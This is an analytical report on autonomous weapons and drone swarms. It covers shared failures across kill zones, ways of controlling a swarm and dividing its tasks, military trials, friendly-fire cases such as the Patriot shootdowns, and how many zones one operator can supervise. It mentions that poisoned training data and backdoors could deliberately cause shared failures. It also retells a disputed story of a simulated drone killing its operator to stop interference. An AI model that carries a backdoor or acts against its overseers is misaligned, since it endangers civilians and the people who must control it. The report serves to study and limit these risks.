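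| Average number of errors, either case | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| Independent errors: chance of at least one | 25% | 94% |
| Shared failure: chance of at least one | 5% | 5% |
| Shared failure: average number of errors in snow | 5.7 | 57 |

When the weapons in every zone share the same fault, most operations still pass without an error. Adding zones hardly changes the chance of a failure, but it multiplies the harm if one occurs. A force could open its ten zones a dozen times without an error, conclude that the weapons were safe, and then attack dozens of civilian vehicles in one morning.

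A cap on attacks is most useful when errors are not independent. If they are independent, three or more occur in the same zone in about 0.3% of operations, so a cap of two attacks per zone would rarely prevent a wrong attack. In the snow, the same cap would limit the force to 20 wrong attacks instead of about 57.

Real weapons would fall somewhere between the two cases, but the way companies build and update their software brings them closer to the shared one. Scaleout acknowledges that Arctic conditions, camouflage and new kinds of target make a fixed model less accurate. Its remedy is to retrain the model and send the new version to individual drones or whole swarms "without manual intervention". Each unit's ground station also trains on what its own drones have seen, and the system merges the results into a common model for every unit. This can help every battalion recognise a new kind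 of camouflage that only one has met, but it could also spread one battalion's mislabelling of a type of van to all the others.

Scaleout also sells tools that simulate poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. An enemy could use either to cause a shared failure on purpose. A force could reduce the danger by trying each update in one zone first, or by running different models in different zones, although models trained on the same pictures may well make the same mistakes. It could also halt every zone after the first wrong attack, but only if someone notices the error and the weapons in the other zones have a working link.

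### How far a tight zone makes a weapon predictable

The best argument for tight limits is that a commander doesn't need to predict which vehicle a weapon will choose if every possible choice is acceptable. Suppose the corps opens one keypad for 20 minutes, after a reconnaissance drone has searched it and found only military trucks. If no civilian vehicles are present, the expected number of wrong matches with civilian vehicles is zero, whatever the error rate. Boulanin and colleagues make a broader case for combining limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings (for example, using it only where there are no civilians), and supervision by a person who can step in. They argue that these measures can reduce the weapon's unpredictability or at least compensate for it.

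But in this example the weapon is safe because no civilians are present, and a geofence doesn't remove anyone from the area. A boundary limits where errors happen but doesn't prevent them. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. A geofence that allowed an attack on the vehicle would probably also have allowed one on debris close by.

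A boundary can even replace target identification. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, described a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and only then switched to what he called "Terminator mode". They had no video feed or other link. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". The account rests on his word, and he said that his company had not repeated the test. If it is accurate, the area was in effect the only limit on the attack, and anyone who was not a Russian soldier was protected only by being outside it.

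Even a small zone can be badly chosen, as the deaths at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 show. Ukrainian officials and experts interviewed for *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) said that Russian operators had programmed a drone to fly to the station. Once close, it was to pick its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by matching its camera images to its training. It hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, adds that the drone was flying with about five others and that none had an antenna for contact with an operator, so nobody could have called them back.

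This evidence comes from one side in the war, but the investigators could examine the drone's stored terrain images and code. Nvidia also confirmed that photographs from two similar drones showed its Jetson Orin computer, from the same family as the one in the Swedish test. According to the investigators, people had confined the drone to a single site, a far tighter limit than a keypad. The site was full of civilians, and the target profile described a civilian object. The harm resulted from those two human choices and from a navigation error that neither the boundary nor the profile could have caught.

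Kramer reports that some experts argue weapons should one day be required to carry such software, because a drone that examines its target is safer than a bomb or shell that cannot detect what it will hit. Whether the drone is safer depends on the attack it replaces. If gunners would otherwise shell a set of coordinates, a weapon that checks for a truck before it strikes may well spare people who have wandered into the area. But if a pilot would otherwise look at each truck, or if there would be no attack because nobody knows where the trucks are, sending the weapon to search a whole keypad puts every vehicle there at risk of being hit by mistake.

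## How a swarm is commanded and how its tasks are divided

If the corps sends one loitering weapon to the forest, staff can decide before launch which area it will search. If it sends a dozen, each weapon needs its own area, and if one crashes, the others may have to cover its area. Staff can plan all of this in advance or leave some of it to software during the flight.

*Swarm Robotics* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes command from control. Command means deciding what a force should do, and control means getting it done by passing on orders, directing movements and checking the results. People still choose a swarm's mission and order its launch. After that, UNIDIR suggests, the swarm could be said to exercise tactical control over its own members, as a flight leader does in a crewed formation.

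### Flight, search and the choice of targets

News reports use "swarm" for machines that coordinate very different things. Some coordinate only their flight, keeping their spacing and arriving together. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of the UTAP-22, an American jet drone that flew in formation with other aircraft as leader or wingman. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, cites the thousand drones that drew the Olympic rings in the sky in 2018. A scripted light show would instead count as what Kallenborn calls "drones en masse", because the drones don't communicate with one another.

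In a coordinated search, the machines also divide the ground among themselves or pass on what they see. In 2016 three American fighters released 103 small Perdix drones, which carried out a surveillance task together. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes ten Swedish quadcopters that sent video of snowy forests to operators on the ground. The drones' flight and observation were coordinated, but this doesn't show that they could divide a search.

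Coordinated choice of targets goes further, because software decides which machine deals with which object. In a US Navy exercise in 2016, 13 uncrewed boats under one supervisor worked together to identify, surround and harass a vessel. A British research project planned for a larger drone to identify a target and pass it to a smaller one. Mistakes in formation flying may cause a collision, and mistakes in a search may leave a field unexamined, but choosing the wrong target can kill civilians. A record of safe formation flights is therefore weak evidence that the same drones can divide targets among themselves.

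### Four control structures

Boulanin and Verbruggen present four ways to control a swarm, taken from a 2014 report by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre. The four differ mainly in where decisions are made, which also affects what a commander can reconstruct later.

| Structure | What the commander orders | What the machines settle among themselves | What the commander can see afterwards | What fails when a link or leader is lost |
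|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central controller | A mission, or each member's task | Almost nothing | Every task the controller gave | Without the controller, nobody gets new tasks. A member without a link has only its last instruction |
| Hierarchy with group leaders | An objective for each group | Leaders divide the work within their groups | Orders to the leaders, and whatever the leaders report | A group without its leader waits for a replacement. Other groups carry on |
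| Agreement by voting or bidding | A list of tasks and a rule for comparing bids | Which member does which task | The final allocation, plus the bids if members saved and sent them | The others can take over a lost member's tasks. If the network splits, each part may reach its own agreement |
| Emergent coordination | Local rules and outer limits | Everything else, by reacting to neighbours | Where each member went, but no record of an assignment | Losing one member changes little. Without a link, the commander can't change the rules |

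A central controller can find a good plan quickly because it has all the information, but it needs a lot of bandwidth to collect the data and send instructions. Kallenborn adds that a central hub is an obvious target and would probably reduce the swarm's range and slow its reactions.

Voting and bidding need less bandwidth but may take several rounds. IEEE's *Swarm Robotics* describes the underlying method, in which robots repeatedly exchange estimates with their neighbours until they agree on a value, such as a heading or a task assignment. No robot has a view of the whole group. This makes the swarm harder to disable, but a commander must assemble a full picture from several machines, some of which may be out of contact or destroyed.

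Emergent coordination can work without any messages between members. Each member might stay 50 metres from its nearest neighbour and move towards ground that looks empty. An enemy then has no messages between members to jam. But if the swarm bunches up at one end of a valley, that is an unintended result of the rules, so there is no faulty order to find and correct.

Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that military planners seemed to prefer decentralised control of swarms because it makes them easier to enlarge and reduces the loss when a member fails. The Pentagon has the same preference in its Swarm Forge programme, which tests companies' drone swarms. In its call for proposals, it asks for software that assigns roles within the swarm and has no single point of failure, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). It also wants operators to intervene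 as little as possible while the swarm stays under "meaningful human command".

### Dividing a search by auction

An invented example with unarmed survey vehicles shows how bidding works. Vehicles A, B and C have to search four areas along a straight road. A starts at kilometre 1, B at kilometre 10 and C at kilometre 21. The areas are at kilometres 2, 6, 12 and 18. Each vehicle's bid is the distance in kilometres that it would have to drive, and the lowest bid wins. These are the opening bids:

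| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 1 | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Vehicle B | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Vehicle C | 19 | 15 | 9 | 3 |

A's bid of 1 is the lowest, so A gets area 1. From then on, A bids from area 1, because it will be there when it starts its next task. B wins area 3 with a bid of 2, and C wins area 4 with a bid of 3. For area 2, A now bids 4, B bids 6 from area 3, and C bids 12 from area 4. A wins, although B was closer to area 2 at the start. The three vehicles will drive 10 kilometres in total.

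Suppose the vehicles drive a kilometre a minute and need ten minutes to search an area. At minute 10, A breaks down with area 1 unfinished. The other vehicles stop receiving its signal, so they auction areas 1 and 2 again. B bids 6 for area 2 and wins. It then bids 4 for area 1, against 16 from C, and wins again. B finishes the last area at minute 42, while C has been idle since minute 13.

C would have been useful if the vehicles had bid the times at which they could finish. B would still get area 2, but C would get area 1 because it could finish at minute 39, while B couldn't finish until minute 42. The search would end three minutes earlier, but the vehicles would drive 22 extra kilometres instead of 10. Whoever wrote the bidding rule chose between a faster search and less driving, perhaps months before anyone chose the areas.

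If A has instead lost its radio but still works, it reaches area 2 at minute 15. B receives no signal from A, so it arrives three minutes later and searches the same ground, which in a survey only wastes time.

### When an approved assignment changes

Suppose a supervisor approved the first allocation because area 2 is a bird reserve and A is the only vehicle quiet enough to enter it. After A breaks down, the auction sends B to the reserve. The auction has worked as designed, but it compares only distances and does not include the supervisor's reason for approving the plan, so the approval, which was sound at minute 0, is out of date by minute 12.

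The software could prompt the supervisor again before B sets off, which requires a working link and a supervisor with time to review the new plan. Alternatively, the supervisor could make the reason part of the rules, so that only A may bid for area 2. The supervisor would then be approving a set of limits instead of a particular allocation, and would have to accept beforehand that the reserve goes unsearched if A fails.

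The problem grows with the number of swarms. A person who approves ten allocations at 09:00 may be responsible for ten different ones by 09:15. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studied the related problem of operator workload in its OFFSET programme. SOFX's *Pentagon taps Shield AI to power LUCAS drone swarms with Hivemind software* describes a military product that immediately reroutes the remaining drones if air defences destroy some of them, while one operator "retains command authority over the swarm". That operator may still not know where each drone is now going.

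A target profile can change during a mission too. The Swarm Forge call for proposals asks for software that can adjust the types of object it recognises and the confidence it needs before declaring a match. If someone lowers the required confidence from 90% to 70%, the drones will accept targets they would have rejected at launch, even if the allocation is still the one the commander approved.

### The US Air Force's playbook

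The US Air Force tried to deal with such changes by approving them in advance. In its Golden Horde programme, the Air Force Research Laboratory fitted small guided bombs with radios, seekers that detect GPS jammers, and processors for coordinating the group. Planners loaded rules of engagement and a playbook of permitted "plays", which are group behaviours that the weapons can switch on or off under set conditions. In AFCEA's *Air Force Advances Weapons That Collaborate*, Colonel Garry Haase, who ran the laboratory's munitions directorate, gave the example of two weapons leaving the group to attack a new threat while the rest continue towards the main target.

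The programme made three test flights.

| Date | Weapons | What the test added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | 2 | Choosing between targets after detecting a jammer | The weapons picked two higher-priority targets but hit a fail-safe point |
| 19 February 2021 | 4 | A target that appeared during the flight, and timed attacks on several targets | The weapons divided the targets among themselves and hit them at coordinated times |
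| 25 May 2021 | 6 | A ground station that sent a new target, and two weapons timed to hit one target | The weapons accepted the update and hit the planned targets |

On the first flight, the coordination software worked but the attack failed. The weapons agreed on two targets, but staff had loaded the software incorrectly, so the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system. The weapons instead came down at a fail-safe point that planners had chosen beforehand. Someone who saw only the messages between the weapons would have expected them to hit the two targets. AFRL reports that engineers fixed the fault before the second flight and tested the repair in simulations that included the actual hardware.

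In the last flight, a ground station outside the swarm sent a message that directed the weapons to a new high-priority target (AFRL, 2021). Such a link lets a commander replace an assignment that no longer applies, while weapons without one have only the playbook to follow.

AFRL considers these weapons semi-autonomous. Its fact sheet, *Golden Horde Colosseum*, says that they attack only targets or "specific target groups" that a person selected during planning, and that their rules specify what happens if they find no acceptable option. *Autonomous collaborative weapons*, an article from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, is more sceptical. It notes AFRL's statement that the weapons do not use artificial intelligence to choose targets, but questions how much control people would keep if later versions could change targets based on their own sensor data.

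Whether the weapons are autonomous depends on what "target group" means. If a planner lists three known missile launchers, the plays only determine which weapon hits which launcher and in what order. If the group is "air defence radars in this area", a weapon may attack a radar that no person knew about, as Harpy does. The weapons would then be autonomous, regardless of what the fact sheet calls them.

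The three flights used 12 bombs. According to Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight*, AFRL updated the software during the series, so the pooled results don't give a failure rate for any one version. AFRL cancelled planned flights with decoys and moved the work into a simulated environment called the Colosseum, where developers can test larger groups at much lower cost.

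### Simulated teams of aircraft

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American company MSBAI, describes simulation tests of a three-layer hierarchy for teams of uncrewed aircraft. A slow planning layer chooses a course of action, a region or a role. A faster layer turns that choice into short stretches of flight path, and a third flies each aircraft, estimates its position and reports deviations. Written rules across all three layers reject an option if too few aircraft or radio links remain to carry it out, keep a chosen option in place for a minimum time, and impose a set fallback when no permitted option is left. The minimum time would make the plan easier for a supervisor to follow, because it couldn't change every few seconds.

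The researchers trained a controller to fly teams to an objective area against opposing aircraft. They counted a run as a success if at least half of the team arrived. In 256 scenarios new to the controller, an early version brought 15% of the aircraft to the area and never succeeded. The final version brought 61% and succeeded in 48% of runs. When they repeated the test with new scenarios, it succeeded in 43%.

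In a separate comparison of two training stages, success rose from 56% to 70%, but the share of runs with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. The controller weighs the distance between aircraft against other factors, so it can accept a higher risk of collision for a better chance of reaching the objective. The written rules don't check that distance. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge this and propose making separation a hard limit with its own independent check. If ten teams flew separate missions at these rates and their collisions were independent, the chance of at least one team having a collision would rise from about 19% to 33%.

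The paper also describes simulations with 200 aircraft, but for these it reports computing speed, not how many aircraft arrived. The learned controller was given its course, such as "left flank" or "disperse", so its success rates don't show how well software would choose one. The simulated jammers were fixed spheres, and messages were lost in a simple random pattern. The experiments are evidence about coordinated flight under those conditions, but they didn't involve choosing ground targets or measure whether a person could follow what the aircraft were doing.

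### One button, five drones

InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) relays an August report by Katrina Manson on a demonstration in which a person chose the target. On a farm in Maryland, an operator for the drone software company Auterion launched five quadcopters, which formed a V. The lead drone's camera showed a working Cold War British tank at the far end of a maize field. On a handheld screen, the operator marked five patches of pixels on the tank, one for each drone, then lifted a safety cover and pressed one button.

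From that moment the drones, which carried chalk instead of explosives, steered themselves. Each tracked its own patch and would have followed the tank if it had moved. They flew about 200 metres and hit the side of the tank one after another.

Humans chose the target and divided the work, so this was not an attack by autonomous weapons, although five drones flew it without a pilot. There was also little time for the situation to change between approval and attack. At an assumed 20 metres a second, the drones would reach the tank in ten seconds, whereas a swarm searching a kill box might attack half an hour after someone approved its plan.

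*Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan) describes an exercise in which an operator marked four vehicles on a screen and the drones attacked them independently. The largest swarm shown by that point had at least 20 drones, though Auterion says the software is designed to support hundreds. In January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator used Auterion's software to attack three inflatable tanks with live explosives. A "leader" drone guided three others to their targets, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). A defence official did not specify whether the test had used artificial intelligence.

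In Ukraine, software from the company Swarmer lets drones divide more of the tasks among themselves. A person decides on the use of lethal force, and the drones then decide which of them attacks first and when, according to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. One Ukrainian officer, with experience of more than 100 such missions, said that people only have to choose the target and can leave everything else to the drones.

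In the Swarm Forge trial in June 2026, the drones took over the first step, proposing a target. InternetUA reports that they had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and that some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickup trucks parked outside the assigned zone. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training, when it had learned to recognise white Toyota Hilux pickups in the desert. Human commanders rejected the proposals, which were wrong about both the vehicles and the boundary.

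The official described the people in these trials as "on the loop", but also said that a commander confirms each choice of target, which puts a human in the loop. If people had only been on the loop, someone would have had to notice the mistake about the pickups in time to intervene. According to the same article, the technology can already complete the whole process without a person.

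## What goes wrong between neighbouring zones

The Swarm Forge drones proposed to attack white pickups that were outside their assigned zone, and human commanders caught the mistake. If another group had been working in that area, its commander would also have needed to know about the proposal. Such problems arise only when a force has several zones open, and they can occur even if every group performs well inside its own zone.

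Suppose the corps opens a whole quadrant as nine keypads, three by three, and gives each keypad its own group of loitering weapons.

### Targets that cross a boundary

At 60 kilometres an hour, a truck crosses a keypad from west to east in about six minutes. If a weapon is closing on the truck when it reaches the boundary, the geofence makes the weapon break off, and the eastern group has to take over. One rule could let the eastern group attack any matching vehicle it finds. Near the boundary, small position errors may then lead each group to place the truck on its own side, so both attack it. Another rule could make the eastern group wait until the western group hands the truck over. This prevents double attacks, but the truck escapes if the handover message is lost.

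The groups also need to pass on decisions not to attack. An operator in the west may have recognised the truck as an aid delivery, but unless the eastern group receives that decision, its weapons will examine the truck again. If each examination carries an independent 0.5% chance of a wrong match, a civilian truck that drives through three zones faces a risk of about 1.5%.

### Passing through another group's zone

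Weapons bound for the far row of keypads have to fly over the nearer rows, where another group may mistake them for something hostile. Crewed aircraft have also been misidentified. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board.

The fighters' task was to search the zone before other aircraft arrived. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's investigative agency, found that the crew of a radar aircraft knew Black Hawk helicopters were in the area but the fighter pilots did not. The pilots twice reported that they could not identify the helicopters electronically, but nobody told them about the Black Hawks. Each pilot then made a single pass, during which he was unlikely to see the markings, and the lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

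According to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the helicopters entered the zone still transmitting the wrong identification code for it, and controllers had not told them to switch to the zone's radio frequency. The president of the accident board blamed the code for the fighters' failure to get an electronic reply, but GAO rejected that conclusion. Crossing the boundary required changing both the code and the frequency, and neither was changed. A weapon that crosses three keypads might have to make such changes twice in one flight.

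### Troops and civilians on the move

Early on 27 February 1991, parts of an American armoured regiment in Iraq crossed the boundary between two US corps, despite orders not to fire past it. They fired on American engineers who were waiting beside a broken-down ammunition carrier, killing one and wounding another. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) found that the regiment's maps were out of date, that coordination along the boundary had "disintegrated", and that commanders had not established where their units were in relation to the line. Some soldiers recognised the vehicles as American before the fatal shots, which came about seven minutes after the first, but nobody stopped the attack.

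A plan can also become outdated while everyone is still following it. On 23 March 2003, an American A-10 attacked a company of US Marines at An Nasiriyah in Iraq. Investigators blamed poor communications links and a battle plan that had changed during the fighting, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). They concluded that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had.

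Civilians receive no status messages. A family that flees an attack in one keypad may drive into the next, so events in one zone can change who is present in another.

### How the coordination grows

A three-by-three grid has 12 shared edges, six running north to south and six east to west. Four keypads also meet at each of four points, and each point adds two diagonal pairs, for a total of 20 neighbouring pairs. If every group has to coordinate with every other, there are 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 pairs.

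| Grid | Shared edges | Neighbouring pairs, with corners | All pairs | Links to a single coordinator | Chance that at least one group misses a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 12 | 20 | 36 | 9 | 17% |
| 5 × 5 | 40 | 72 | 300 | 25 | 40% |
| 10 × 10 | 180 | 342 | 4,950 | 100 | 87% |

The last column assumes that each group has an independent 2% chance of missing any one status message.

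Which pairs of zones to count depends on what the groups share. For trucks on roads that don't pass through a corner, it is enough to count zones that share an edge. Drones can fly diagonally, so zones that meet at a corner count too. Every pair counts if the groups use the same radio frequencies or fly through one another's zones. Kallenborn considers information exchange the main limit on the size of a single swarm and expects greater computing power to raise that limit. More computing power helps staff less if they still track zone status by hand.

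Delay makes an outdated status more dangerous. If a closure order takes 90 seconds to arrive, a weapon flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres in the meantime, about 40% of the width of a keypad. A geofence keeps the weapon inside its zone, but it doesn't protect the corps's own troops if the corps has just closed the zone to let them in. If a coordinator calls nine groups in turn and each call takes 30 seconds, the last call ends after four and a half minutes, by which time that group's weapons could have flown 7.5 kilometres.

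### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented precedent is Patriot, an American ground-based missile system that shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Its software classified objects on radar while crews supervised. It was deployed to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals much as Harpy does.

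On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading towards them. The aircraft's transponder should have identified it as friendly but did not respond. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The Patriot's software had criteria for anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq, and they were so broad that a descending jet met them. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

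Several other causes lay outside the battery. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the identification modes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the crew did not know about. The Tornado followed the published return procedure, but its planners had not taken account of the Patriots' positions and range.

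US Central Command's investigation put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that the investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. The British findings are more useful for planning zones because they show how one crew can fire on another's aircraft while both are following their rules.

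On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot whose F/A-18 was returning to its carrier. SOFREP's *Aviation History* describes White's flight as a kill box interdiction and close air support mission. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Because the batteries and the command centre agreed, everyone became "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch.

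Agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. If two independent sensors each make a certain mistake once in 1,000 times, both will make it once in a million. Two batteries with the same software, watching the same jet, might both make it nearly once in 1,000 times. A shared software fault is likely but not established, because the official summary does not explain why a jet looked like a missile.

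### What the inquiries recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, so even an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. The board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in exercises, and that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships lacked a reliable shared picture of the airspace. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy battery.

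The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and none caused damage. But the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each of those missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control and providing safe return corridors for aircraft.

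Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, calculated that two of the American units' 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Hawley traced the problem to "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate tasks without working out what remains for people to do. Earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air.

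### Where the comparison with swarms fails

CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws lessons from Patriot's history for newer autonomous systems, but the comparison has limits. The Patriot crews believed that a missile was about to hit them or the troops they were defending, so waiting seemed dangerous. If a weapon hunting supply trucks waits, it risks only losing its target, so a rule to hold fire in doubtful cases is much less risky.

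In other respects swarms are harder to control. In *Increasing complexity* (2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch point out that older air defence guns stay in one place, close to their users, and fire at simple targets such as incoming shells. A swarm moves, and its operator may be far away. Military aircraft also carry transponders, which engineers can repair or improve, but civilian trucks have no equivalent. Automatic links between swarms could prevent the isolation that affected the battery that shot down the Tornado, but they could also spread one swarm's mistake to all its neighbours within seconds.

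Crewed forces still make similar errors. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets within about a minute and hit one. It also targeted a third. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators called the incident avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the ship and its strike group had too few chances to train together.

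On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that a preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting". But the Pentagon has just adopted this phrase to replace "friendly fire", according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), so it does not explain the cause. The same article says that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, although AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites later reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have been responsible.

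### When autonomous systems react to one another

Two autonomous systems can each follow a sensible rule and together produce a result that nobody planned. In a hypothetical example, one side's interceptor drones attack anything that flies within 500 metres of a road. The other side's search swarm sends two more drones to the same place for each one it loses. One drone strays too close and the interceptors destroy it. The swarm sends two more, then four, eight and sixteen, and after five rounds it has lost 31 drones, even if the road was empty. If each round takes 30 seconds, a supervisor's order that takes 90 seconds to arrive will come three rounds late.

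Neighbouring groups on the same side could set off a similar chain, but their commanders can test the two sets of rules together beforehand. They can't test their rules with an enemy's software or send the enemy a closure order. Even forces that want to avoid each other may communicate slowly. After a mistaken air strike at Dayr Az Zawr in Syria, U.S. Central Command (2016) called for better use of its safety hotline with Russia, so that critical information would reach available staff faster. Drones may react to one another several times before anyone answers a hotline call.

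There is no well-documented public case of such a chain reaction between opposing swarms. The closest observed event is probably the loss of White's F/A-18, in which two automated systems reinforced the same error, but people relayed the reports and ordered the launch. The simulation evidence is mostly about movement, such as collisions within teams of aircraft in MSBAI's tests.

Kayser and Pletsch rely on argument to support the wider claim that mobile and cooperating weapons make the time and place of an attack harder to predict. They compare the design of such weapons with that of older defences, and the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. They also retell a story about a simulated drone that killed its operator to stop the operator interfering. The US Air Force denied that the test took place, and they reply that what matters is that it could have happened. That possibility may be a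 reason to test for such behaviour, but it is not evidence of how often the behaviour would occur.

### Buffers, timetables and coordinators

The simplest remedy is a buffer strip along each boundary, in which no group may attack. The strip should be at least as wide as the distance that people or weapons can move before a closure order arrives, plus an allowance for navigation errors. Friendly vehicles moving at 40 kilometres an hour travel one kilometre in 90 seconds. The table shows how much of a zone at 48 degrees north stays open to attack when the strip runs inside every edge.

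| Width of strip inside each edge | Share left open, nine separate keypads | Share left open, nine keypads run as one zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 75% | 91% |
| 1 km | 53% | 83% |
| 2.5 km | 9% | 60% |

A strip wide enough for a weapon moving at 100 kilometres an hour would take up almost all of a single keypad. Enemy drivers may also discover the strips and use them as safe roads. Running all nine keypads as one zone removes the internal boundaries, but the corps then can't close one keypad and leave the others open.

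A more flexible rule forbids attacks near a boundary unless a person approves them after checking with the neighbouring group. Weapons can still watch the strip. This recovers some coverage, but the check takes time. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour crosses a one-kilometre strip in a minute, so a 90-second check comes too late unless the truck is driving along the strip. If the weapon has lost its link, nobody can approve the attack and the strip becomes an ordinary buffer.

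Staggered times let the corps use every keypad, but not all at once. On a three-by-three grid, the corps could open keypads in a chequerboard pattern, five in one shift and four in the next, so that no two with a shared edge are open together. With three minutes between shifts to confirm closure, each keypad is open for 27 minutes an hour. If keypads that touch at a corner must also take turns, the corps needs four shifts, and each keypad is open for only 12 minutes an hour. The method works without a radio link because the weapons can store these times before launch. However, trucks can pass through whichever keypads are closed.

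Safe corridors, which the Defense Science Board recommended for aircraft, could let weapons in transit pass through other groups' zones. A north-south corridor one kilometre wide would take up about 16% of a keypad if the local group could not attack there. A corridor works only if every group has the current route. Following its published procedure did not protect the Tornado from a battery whose position the planners had ignored.

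A single coordinator reduces the 36 possible pairs to nine links and can settle who attacks a truck on a boundary. But decisions may have to wait in a queue, and losing the coordinator affects every zone. A coordinator can also fail to pass on correct information it has. In 1994, some of the radar aircraft's crew knew that the Black Hawks were American but did not tell the crewmates overseeing the fighters, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). After the shootdown, the US military added the helicopters' flight times to the daily air tasking order, so fighter pilots no longer had to rely on the radar aircraft's crew for them.

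## How many zones one person can supervise

A coordinator for nine zones has to settle disputes among them one at a time. If the weapons also need a person's approval for each attack, the number of zones a force can open depends on how fast that person can work. Robotics researchers estimate such limits with a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once.

### The fan-out estimate

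Fan-out is roughly the time a robot can work alone, divided by the time each interaction with it takes, plus one. If a survey robot works alone for five minutes and then needs a minute of attention, its operator can attend to five other robots before coming back to it. The fan-out is 5 ÷ 1 + 1, or six robots.

The formula assumes that the operator is free whenever a robot needs help and notices at once. Researchers later corrected it by adding two delays to the interaction time: the time a robot waits while the operator is busy with another robot, and the time it waits because the operator has lost track of it. If each delay averages 20 seconds, an interaction in effect takes 100 seconds instead of 60, and the fan-out falls to four.

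Measured limits have often been low. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early experiments in which people assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. In *Plan or not* (2014), a study of remote search and rescue, the fan-out (an estimate of how many robots one person can control at once) was 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not.

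Estimates are much higher for robots that seldom need help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a person spent stepping in while a single robot practised handling objects. For a test tube, the most demanding of four tasks, the researchers calculated that ten robots would take up 31% of one operator's time. At that rate, about 32 robots would take up all of it. But the researchers never ran ten robots together, and they warn that such averages don't limit how long robots may wait or how many may need help at once.

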